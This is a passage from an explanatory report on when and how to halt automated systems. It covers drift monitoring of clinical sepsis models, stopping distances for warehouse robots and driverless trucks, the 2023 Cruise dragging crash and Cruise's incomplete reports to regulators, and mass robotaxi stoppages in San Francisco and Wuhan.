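Pooling three months of cases almost eliminates spurious trips, but a model that fails in January may then keep running until the end of March. The middle row represents a slow decline. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. The model missed one more case in every 11 and gave seven more false alarms for every 89 patients without sepsis. A similar loss would take a model from 0.80 to about 0.71. That is still above the floor, so the rule would count a halt at that level as a spurious trip even though the model has got worse.

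The rule reliably detects large failures. At the 0.33 sensitivity that Michigan measured, it would fire in more than 99% of months, even with only 20 cases a month. A large hospital has more cases than that. Michigan recorded 1,345 visits with sepsis in the four months of the version 2 study, or about 336 a month, which is enough to estimate a sensitivity near 0.80 to within about four percentage points. But only 45 of those visits, about 11 a month, were by Hispanic patients, so the hospital could detect a general failure within weeks and still miss one that affected a single group.

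Statisticians usually handle this by calculating a range of plausible values, but the range doesn't settle whether a hospital should need proof of safety to keep a model running or proof of danger to halt it. If a model catches 16 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. Requiring proof of safety would halt this model, although it is performing exactly as intended, while requiring proof of danger would keep it running until it caught 8 or fewer of 20. With so few cases, crossing the threshold should probably trigger a prompt human review, with automatic shutdown kept for unmistakable faults such as a missing input.

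### Late and altered outcomes

To calculate sensitivity, a hospital has to know which patients really had sepsis, and it learns this late. The definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used requires a laboratory culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and a measurable worsening of organ function around the same time. Staff can't apply it until those records are complete, so a monthly sensitivity figure describes patients whose treatment is largely over.

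Treatment also changes the outcome. Suppose 20 patients are heading for sepsis, and the model flags 16 and misses 4. Staff treat the flagged patients early, and 10 of them never develop organ damage. The records then contain only 10 cases of sepsis, 6 of which the model flagged. Its observed sensitivity is 0.60, so the rule switches the model off even though it helped prevent organ damage in 10 patients.

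The bias can also run the other way and make the model look better than it is. An alert may prompt a nurse or doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so a borderline patient is counted as a correct prediction. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of the first version in two county emergency departments, lists this as a limitation because the alert was live throughout. The orders may also have influenced later scores.

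Running a model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, avoids both problems. Finlayson and colleagues suggest doing this when a hospital introduces a model to a new setting. To test a model already in use this way, the hospital would have to turn off the model's alerts before knowing whether it should.

### Watching the inputs instead

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs without waiting for outcomes. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Mayo Clinic does this for Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. Four people take monthly turns checking the model every Monday and Thursday, usually for 5 to 10 minutes. Their software compares the last two weeks of scores, and each of the model's 126 inputs, with its training data.

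These checks found a gradual fall in the number of blood tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. The fall appeared because the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model did not recognise, not because doctors had stopped ordering the test. The team fixed the fault by linking the new code to the old input, so there was no need to switch the model off.

Input checks have plenty of data but are only indirectly relevant to whether a model should be switched off. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that no data shift resulted when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test. Statistical tests also produce false positives. Mayo's historical charts flag an input when its test gives a probability below 5%, so about six of 126 inputs would be flagged by chance even if nothing had changed. Faust and colleagues say that one team member may dismiss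 a 5% shift that another thinks needs immediate action, and that the team settles such cases by email discussion.

### The AEGIS rules

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turns checks of both kinds into fixed rules for a model that its makers keep retraining. In each round, the software makes one of four decisions about the new candidate model, and it can also raise a separate alarm about the model already in use. The sepsis test used the following settings, where specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves unflagged.

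| Output | Model concerned | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Candidate | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Candidate | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model |
| Conditional approval | Candidate | 30% to 70% of monitored inputs have shifted |
| Approve | Candidate | None of the above |
| Alarm | Model in use | Sensitivity below 0.65 on new data, a clear fall from its tested level, or more than 90% of inputs shifted |

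The researchers ran 11 rounds on public intensive-care records, testing every candidate on the same 4,067 patients. Six rounds with ordinary data all ended in approval. Adding patients from a second hospital led to conditional approval, and a later drop in sensitivity to 0.702 led to clinical review. In the last round, sensitivity fell to 0.428 and the software rejected the candidate.

The researchers caused that collapse on purpose by reversing 80% of the positive labels and 30% of the negative ones in a batch of 25,000 records and adding heavy noise. The rejection confirms that the software applies its floor, but not that it would catch a realistic decline in time. The area under the curve stayed at 0.912 in that round, so a hospital that monitored only this figure would have seen almost nothing wrong.

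The settings, which the researchers call illustrative, also have a gap. A shift in 80% of inputs is too large for conditional approval but too small to trigger the drift alarm, so a candidate that passes its other checks gets full approval. AEGIS recommends confidence intervals for samples below about 500, but sensitivity depends only on the sepsis cases, and at Michigan's 7% rate, 500 hospital stays would include only 35 of them.

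The result is awkward when AEGIS rejects a new model and raises an alarm at the same time, because the model in use is at risk and no replacement qualifies. This happened in the corrupted sepsis round and again when the researchers applied AEGIS to real brain scans. In the brain scan test, the alarm went off because a score for how closely the model's tumour outlines matched the experts' fell from 0.910 to 0.900. With batches of around 200 patients, a change that small could easily be chance.

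Afdideh and colleagues treat this combination as a matter for regulators, but ward staff need a decision the same day. The hospital can keep the weakened model with a warning, return to an older version, or switch the model off and rely on its staff. An older version won't help if the fault is in the data feed both versions share, just as a pump's two suspension rules both fail when the sensor they share is wrong. Otherwise, the choice depends on how well the staff manage without the model, which AEGIS does not measure.

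### Who decides, and what staff do next

At Michigan a committee decided, and other hospitals have similar bodies. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a central committee at the University of Wisconsin's health system that appoints a subcommittee for each model. The committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. Both retired tools had served their purpose. One forecast busy days in the emergency department, and the hospital no longer needed it after increasing daily staffing. The record includes no removal for poor performance, so it doesn't show how quickly the committee would act if a model failed. The committee may also be unaware of AI that vendors have built into larger products, and therefore unable to switch it off.

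Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, advise hospitals to keep a searchable inventory of their AI tools. Before launch, the team responsible for a tool should set its safety thresholds, plan how to pause or disable it, and name the person accountable for the final safety decision. It should also prepare a substitute workflow for when the tool is offline. They say that no practices for keeping patients safe around clinical AI are widely adopted, but they don't report how many hospitals have plans like these.

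A sensible plan would let a named person on duty suspend a model's alerts at once, because a committee can't meet every time a ward gets too many of them at night. The committee would then decide whether to restore them. Mayo uses a colour code to tell clinical staff the tool's status. Blue means normal operation, green a minor change in layout, and yellow possible problems such as day-old scores, which staff may use at their discretion. Red means they should not use the tool until someone has fixed it. Staff should also reassess patients whom the faulty model recently scored as low risk, because switching it off does not correct judgements they have already made.

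A hospital that switches off its sepsis model still needs a way to screen patients, since international guidelines strongly recommend sepsis screening. The fallback has to work under the conditions that caused the halt. In April 2020, the obvious fallback, an older checklist based on signs such as temperature, heart rate and breathing rate, would probably have flagged many COVID-19 patients too.

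Downtime is also more common than dramatic failures suggest. Faust and colleagues list a server restart the team wasn't told about, certificate problems, and a delayed overnight database update that spoiled the morning's scores. Staff will need the substitute workflow for ordinary outages, and they can practise it during planned maintenance.

### The cost of taking a tool away

More patients may die if a hospital withdraws a useful alert. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). This is an association across many kinds of alert, so it doesn't show that a failing model has the same benefit, or that switching one off would increase deaths by a matching amount. In 2021, Wong, Cao and colleagues judged that sepsis warning systems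 had not reliably improved outcomes.

Staff who rely on a model may also be worse off after it is switched off than if they had never had it, because they may have stopped doing their own checks and newer colleagues may never have learned them. Finlayson and colleagues cite a system for reading mammograms on which radiologists relied so heavily that they became worse at detecting disease. Those radiologists were still using the system, so the example doesn't show how well people perform after losing a tool or how soon their skill returns.

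As a precaution, the hospital could have clinicians regularly record their own judgement of a patient before they see the score. This would keep them in practice and give the hospital an estimate of how many cases they recognise unaided, which it needs to set a sensible floor.

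## How do warehouse robots and driverless trucks come to a safe stop?

A warehouse robot is easier to halt safely than an insulin pump because nobody's health depends on the robot continuing to run. Once it stands still on a level floor, it has usually reached its safe state. A driverless truck travels about twenty times as fast and among other traffic, so stopping in the wrong place can cause a fatal crash.

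### The protective field

The main international standard for mobile robots in warehouses and factories is ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks*, now in its second edition (ISO, 2023). Its "trucks" are machines such as automated guided vehicles, autonomous mobile robots and "bots", not lorries (ISO, 2023). The first edition appeared in 2020, 23 years after the European standard that preceded it, and Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) calls it long overdue.

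Many warehouse robots carry a safety laser scanner close to the floor. It sweeps a beam across the area ahead and measures the distance to whatever reflects the light. An engineer programs a protective field, an area that must be empty while the robot moves. If anything enters the field, the scanner switches off the signal that allows the robot to drive, and the brakes come on.

The field has to be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance, which has two parts. The robot first travels at full speed *v* during the reaction time *t*, and then slows at a steady rate *a*:

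$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², travels 0.45 + 1.125, or about 1.6 metres, before it stops. If a heavy load or a slippery floor halves the braking, the stopping distance rises to 2.7 metres. The engineer has to size the protective field for the worst load and floor the robot will meet, with some margin for measurement error.

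The formula also assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking briskly towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would meet it about half a second after entering a 1.6-metre field, while it was still moving at nearly 1.3 m/s. The robot would need a field of about 4.5 metres to stop before that person reached it, but a field that long would also make it stop for people who would not come near it.

Robots switch between fields according to speed, because a fixed field of even 1.6 metres would keep a robot from reaching a shelf. At 0.3 m/s the same robot needs a field of only about 14 centimetres, so it can creep up to a loading point. Many robots also have a longer warning field, which slows them when someone enters it and so avoids many full stops.

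Because the scanner's protective field changes with the robot's speed, the speed measurement is as important as the scanner. If a faulty sensor reported 0.3 m/s when the robot was moving at 1.5 m/s, the scanner would guard only 14 centimetres of a 1.6-metre stopping distance. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* lists speed control, person detection and braking among the measures that ISO 3691-4 calls for. The standard sets a performance level, or grade of reliability, for each safety function according to its hazards, and some functions rely on the brakes and especially on person detection (TÜV Rheinland, 2021).

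The robot also needs an emergency stop button for dangers that the scanner can't detect, such as a load starting to slip. When the robot stops because something is in its protective field, it may restart once the field is clear, but after an emergency stop it must wait for a person to reset it.

### Why the scanner is separate from the route planner

The software that plans a robot's route may use machine learning, and its makers may update it every few weeks. Nobody can list all the ways it might fail. The scanner has a much simpler job. It compares measured distances with a stored shape and controls the drive and brakes through its own circuit. The planner may use the scanner's measurements to navigate, but it must not be able to override the stop. That way, even if the planner steers straight at a worker, the scanner stops the robot when the worker is within the stored shape.

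The scanner stops the robot whenever it detects an object, without needing to identify it as a worker, a pallet or a scrap of plastic wrap. This causes some unnecessary stops, but it removes the possibility that the software will misclassify a person as something harmless.

Separation doesn't help when the scanner misses something. A beam at ankle height can pass beneath a tabletop or a raised fork. The scanner also can't detect when a load overhangs the robot's front edge and will reach a person before the robot does. Engineers handle these cases with extra sensors, limits on the load, or routes closed to people.

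### Stopping a robot by radio

A button on the machine is little use to someone twenty metres away, so many sites add a wireless stop. In safe designs, the transmitter regularly sends a message that permits the robot to move, and the robot halts when the messages cease. This applies the watchdog principle to a radio link. If the transmitter instead sent a stop command only when someone pressed the button, a flat battery or a steel rack could keep the command from reaching the robot without anyone noticing. Each permission message also needs a number or time stamp, so that an old one delayed in the network can't keep the robot running.

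The designer has to choose how many missing messages should cause a halt. Suppose the transmitter sends ten messages a second and the radio link loses one in ten at random.

| Missed messages before a halt | Extra travel at 1.5 m/s | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 m | About 2 minutes |
| 5 | 0.75 m | About 3 hours |
| 8 | 1.2 m | About 4 months |

Allowing eight missed messages instead of three adds less than a metre to the stopping distance, but even eight may not be enough, because real losses come in bunches. A robot that drives behind a metal rack may lose every message until it comes out. A site with such dead spots has to fix its radio coverage, since no sensible limit on missed messages will make up for them.

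The wireless stop only supplements the scanner, because even with perfect reception, a person has to see the danger and press the button, which takes far longer than 0.3 seconds.

### Why a truck cannot use the same method

A truck travelling at 29 m/s (about 104 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 3 m/s², covers 14.5 metres before it begins to slow and another 140 while braking. The total is about 155 metres, nearly a hundred times the robot's distance, and the stop takes ten seconds. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 2 m/s², the truck needs 225 metres to stop.

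Quick reactions shorten a truck's stopping distance only a little. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would add 29 metres, less than a fifth of the computer's total on a dry road. Most of the distance comes from the truck's speed, so slowing down in rain or fog shortens it more than a faster computer would.

A protective field 155 metres long would be useless on a motorway, because there would nearly always be a vehicle in it. The truck can follow other traffic only by predicting where the other vehicles will go. Its driving software has to distinguish a car that is keeping pace from one that has stopped, and a person standing at the roadside from one about to step out. The warehouse scanner works without such judgements. When the truck's software gets one wrong, there may be no simple backup device that can stop the truck in time.

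### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the recommended practice that defines the levels of driving automation, calls a driverless vehicle's safe state the "minimal risk condition." Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this term is too strong, because J3016 describes only a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available. He also notes that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

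California's rules describe "a low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle adopts automatically when its driving system fails or when a human driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, according to a filing by Cruise (2024), the robotaxi company then majority-owned by General Motors. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, deals mainly with the unresponsive driver. The system gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over in ordinary cases. If the driver doesn't respond, it switches on the hazard lights and slows the vehicle, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

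A driverless truck could stop in its lane, on the shoulder or at a chosen place such as a rest area. Stopping in lane is easiest for a damaged truck but leaves it in the path of traffic. A shoulder is usually better, if there is one and it is wide enough. A rest area is better still, but if it is three kilometres ahead and the truck slows to 15 m/s, the truck has to keep driving for another 200 seconds after something has gone wrong.

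For those 200 seconds the truck must be fail-operational. It needs a second way to brake, a second way to steer, a separate power supply for each, and enough working sensors and computing to follow the road. The springs that apply a truck's brakes when the air pressure fails are no substitute, because they stop the truck wherever it is. The duplicates must also be independent, because two steering motors that draw on one battery will both fail when the battery does.

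The filing sets out how Cruise matched the stop to the damage, in five "degraded states".

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip under tighter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup and steers clear of places such as intersections |
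| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The worse the fault, the fewer places the car can stop. The scale ranks only faults in the car, but a car with no faults may still have to stop because of something that happens on the road.

### A driverless truck at the roadside

After a truck stops, the traffic behind it still needs a warning, but a driverless truck has nobody to set out the warning devices. American rules give a truck driver ten minutes to place three of them, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway, the farthest stands about 61 metres behind the truck.

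Aurora Innovation, which began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, had joined the robotaxi company Waymo in asking to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, refused in December 2024. Aurora took the agency to court, and in October 2025 the agency granted it a temporary waiver. By then Aurora had put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer.

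Beacons on a stopped truck's cab start flashing at once, while warning triangles may take ten minutes to appear and require somebody to walk beside fast traffic. But a triangle can be placed before a bend or hill, where approaching drivers can't yet see a light on the cab. At 29 m/s, a driver reaches the truck about two seconds after passing the farthest triangle, so on a straight road most of the benefit must come from seeing the triangle from a distance. The choice between them should depend on how soon approaching drivers notice each warning and slow down in daylight, darkness and rain, which road trials could measure.

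### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. The Cruise filing contains two reports that the company commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the car's behaviour and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise told regulators.

At about 9:30 that evening, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, where a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, and its driver fled.

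The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but its software identified her only intermittently after the Nissan struck her. It eventually detected something in the road ahead, much as a warehouse scanner would have, and commanded braking a quarter of a second before contact. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the first contact.

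Whether the car could have avoided her is disputed. She entered its lane when the car was 6.6 metres away and moving at 8.2 m/s. If the brakes had engaged within 0.2 seconds, the car would have needed to slow at about 7 m/s² to stop in time, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. If they had engaged after half a second, it would have needed 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Koopman, citing Exponent's own analysis, concludes that an immediate response would have prevented the collision.

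Exponent's summary is more lenient, and suggests that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the speeds in the same report. The robotaxi was then about 23 metres from the point where it hit her, and braking at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay would have stopped it in about 9 metres. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably not have avoided her either is more plausible, since few people would have expected the Nissan to throw her sideways.

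### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second. It then pulled forward with the woman underneath, reached 12 km/h and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise's software based the car's response to a collision on an estimate of its severity, which depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. Exponent found, according to the Cruise filing, that a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. The software used the object's last tracked position to locate the impact. Just before contact, the car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar (laser sensors), leaving only a raised leg in view. The software recorded a side impact and directed the car to stop in the outermost lane.

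The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and moved the car to find a better one. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. But the car's design relied on an accurate picture of the scene, which the collision had made hard to get.

The software misjudged the woman's location. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but after the impact the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have helped by itself, because Cruise's collision rules already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person.

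A much cruder signal ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel turned out of step with the others, and at 5.8 seconds this mismatch put the car into a degraded state. The car stopped three seconds later. Without the mismatch, it might have kept going for up to 30 metres to find a place to stop. Like the warehouse scanner, this trigger responded to a physical effect and did not depend on how the software interpreted the scene, but it still took about four seconds to act after the car moved off.

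Koopman argues that after a collision a vehicle should stay still until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. A short wait would have let a person look before the car moved. Exponent also accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

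Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly out of the way. The criticism was reasonable, since a stationary car can block an ambulance, and later stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan gave it further support. But waiting ten or twenty seconds for remote staff to decide would seldom do much harm. The harder problem is that the staff might have approved the same manoeuvre. They saw slightly delayed video, and although one operator reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, the centre classed the event as a "minor collision".

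The next day, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the whole fleet off the road until they could improve the detection of pedestrians underneath a car or beyond the area immediately around it. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall record. The crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. That record is relevant to how often such a crash might recur, but not to what the cars would do if it did. Until Cruise changed the software, another car that misjudged an impact in the same way could also pull forward.

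### What Cruise told the regulators

According to Quinn Emanuel's account in the Cruise filing, an employee posted in an internal channel at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met its regulators that day. A company lawyer preparing for a call with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described the movement as the "biggest issue candidly".

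Nobody mentioned the dragging on the call. Cruise's staff had planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and wait for questions, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. They sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later, Cruise filed a written report that omitted the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash. In a second report, due within ten days, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It first included the dragging in its third report.

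The meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) went much the same way. Cruise's staff mostly remembered showing the full video, while the DMV's officials believed it had ended at the first stop. A forensic search of the presenter's computer could not establish what the officials had seen, although the car's recordings showed what had happened on the road. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, but considered the argument beside the point because nobody had told the officials about the dragging. Cruise showed journalists a video that left the dragging out. Even after its managers knew otherwise, it kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately.

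On 24 October 2023, the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) sets no end date. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead them. The firm interviewed no regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that its clients included General Motors, whose internal discussions the report omits. Later penalties cast some doubt on that finding. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order in which NHTSA cited several incomplete reports, two of them about this crash (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*).

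In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and meet compliance duties for three years in return for deferred prosecution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A month later, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

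## What happens when a whole fleet or service halts at once?

Stopping is usually the cautious option for a robotaxi when its software can't determine what to do next at a junction. Other drivers go round it, and company staff send it guidance on how to proceed. When several hundred robotaxis stop in one part of a city, other drivers may have no way round them, and the company may have too few staff to guide them.

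The risk of a mass halt is hard to judge from how often single cars stall. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling in any hour, independently of the others, and a stalled car blocks the road for ten minutes. About one car will then stall each hour, and a hundred will practically never be stalled together. A mass halt needs a common cause, such as a power cut, a lost network or a command sent to every car. Fleets are exposed to such causes because their cars share software, a network and support staff.

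### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked a remote worker, who advises the car but doesn't drive it, to confirm its choice before the car moved. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came in faster than staff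 could answer, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies.

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages to the state regulator, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. The stoppages lasted two minutes or more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The 7,000 crossings don't show that stoppages were rare, because a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed may appear in both counts.

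At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie had to phone Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. People had to go out and retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo says its own crews and tow trucks retrieved nearly all of them and first responders moved two, while the head of the city's emergency department described her colleagues as "a default roadside assistance".

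The blackout would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis, and these figures don't measure how much worse the robotaxis made it. The emergency hotline failed under the same load that made it necessary. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to first responders.

### How the backlog grows

Take an invented fleet in which 600 cars request help at the same moment. Thirty staff answer, and each request takes one minute. With *N* requests, *c* staff and *s* minutes per request, the last car moves off after

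$$T_{\text{last}} = \frac{N \times s}{c} = \frac{600 \times 1}{30} = 20 \text{ minutes}$$

The average wait is about ten minutes. That would be tolerable if it happened once, but in a blackout a car that gets its answer drives on to the next dark signal and may ask again. The wait then depends on how long each car can drive between requests. Suppose the 600 cars normally drive for 30 minutes between requests. They send about 19 requests a minute, the staff can answer 30, and hardly any car has to wait. If the blackout cuts those 30 minutes to 10, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, and the queue grows until half the fleet is waiting.

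| Cars in the dark area | Minutes driven between requests | Staff | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 30 | About 20 |
| 600 | 10 | 30 | About 300 |
| 600 | 10 | 60 | About 57 |
| 300 | 10 | 30 | About 30 |

Tripling the rate of requests multiplies the number of stopped cars by fifteen. A company that watched only its average response time would see little wrong until shortly before the system became overloaded.

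Real queues can be worse. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that robotaxi companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some of the stalled Waymos were blocking each other. Advice to a blocked car doesn't help until someone has moved the car in its way.

If 30 of the 600 cars are blocking ambulances, staff who answer those first will clear them all within a minute, and no other car will wait more than an extra minute. To do this, staff need to know which cars are blocking ambulances. In San Francisco, the people who had that information were stuck on hold.

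### Whether Waymo should have paused sooner

The first complaint about a stalled Waymo reached the city's helpline at about 2:30 p.m., moments after the blackout started, according to a news story reposted by Lightsource. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday. Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise collision is in the previous section, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened after an earthquake.

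Waymo replied that it did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. It had also relied on the power company's estimates of when power would return, which were too optimistic. The city's rail services had also been cut back, so a rider put out of a car might have had no other way home.

That is a good reason to finish trips, but not to start new ones. In the table, halving the number of cars in the dark area reduces the stopped cars from 300 to 30, a bigger improvement than doubling the staff. Waymo could have refused new trips and steered empty cars away while riders already on board finished their journeys. Koopman seems right about that, but pausing at the first stall would go too far, because robotaxis also stall on ordinary days and the company would face constant needless pauses. A better trigger might be the age of the oldest unanswered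 request. A rule that stopped new bookings once a car had waited three minutes for a response would track the backlog and wouldn't need a forecast from the power company.

When Waymo paused its service, it told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to congestion.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now sends its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It told the supervisors in March 2026 that it had also trained its hotline dispatchers, set up a system for ranking problems by urgency and improved its staffing for major incidents. It had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars even if every operator were on shift at once. Its representatives would not say how many people it had added, or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into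 the cars' software, which the fire and emergency departments had asked for.

Fewer requests for confirmation should shorten the queue. But Waymo introduced those checks for safety, and removing them means the car makes more decisions at dark junctions without human confirmation. The change is worthwhile if remote staff nearly always approved what the car proposed, which Waymo can check in its records.

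A state law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a hotline on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Three days after that deadline, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Crowds and heavy traffic caused the stoppages this time, so an update for power cuts would not have prevented them. Mayor Lurie has since asked the state to make companies prove before deployment that their cars can handle large events.

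### The Wuhan stoppage

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, has its largest fleet in Wuhan, in central China. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that the fleet has more than 1,000 driverless cars. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people began reporting to the police that Apollo Go cars were stuck in the road. A traffic officer counted at least 100, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some had stopped on elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing.

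The doors still opened, but riders on the elevated roads had nowhere safe to go and could not count on reaching support. A man named Lu was stuck on the Third Ring Road with fast trucks passing on both sides. He told reporters that the car's SOS function did not connect and that calls from the rear-seat screen kept cutting off, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, and he got away at about eleven, when the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. Another rider got through on the SOS button in about ten seconds, and a staff member told him to get out.

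The police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Stopping in lane with the hazard lights on may be an acceptable minimal risk condition for one car on a quiet street. It is a poor one on an elevated ring road at night, and a collision becomes more likely when a hundred cars stop this way. Lu's car was evidently able to reach the shoulder by the end, so it is fair to ask why it didn't go there at the start.

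### What caused it

The only official finding is the police's preliminary one, "system failure", which could describe almost anything. Two more specific explanations have circulated.

In the first, the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a communication breakdown rather than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, states as fact that the lost connection made the cars stop in place, but gives no source. Lu's car also played a message citing a "network issue".

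The second explanation is that Baidu's engineers stopped the cars themselves. Carscoops (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that the engineers had commanded the cars to stop and collect data on the spot, and that up to 200 were affected. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* attributes the same account to Nikkei Asia and Reuters and describes it as the investigation's preliminary conclusion, with a final report due by the end of May. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised on 2 April to publish its findings. Neither explanation is established. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

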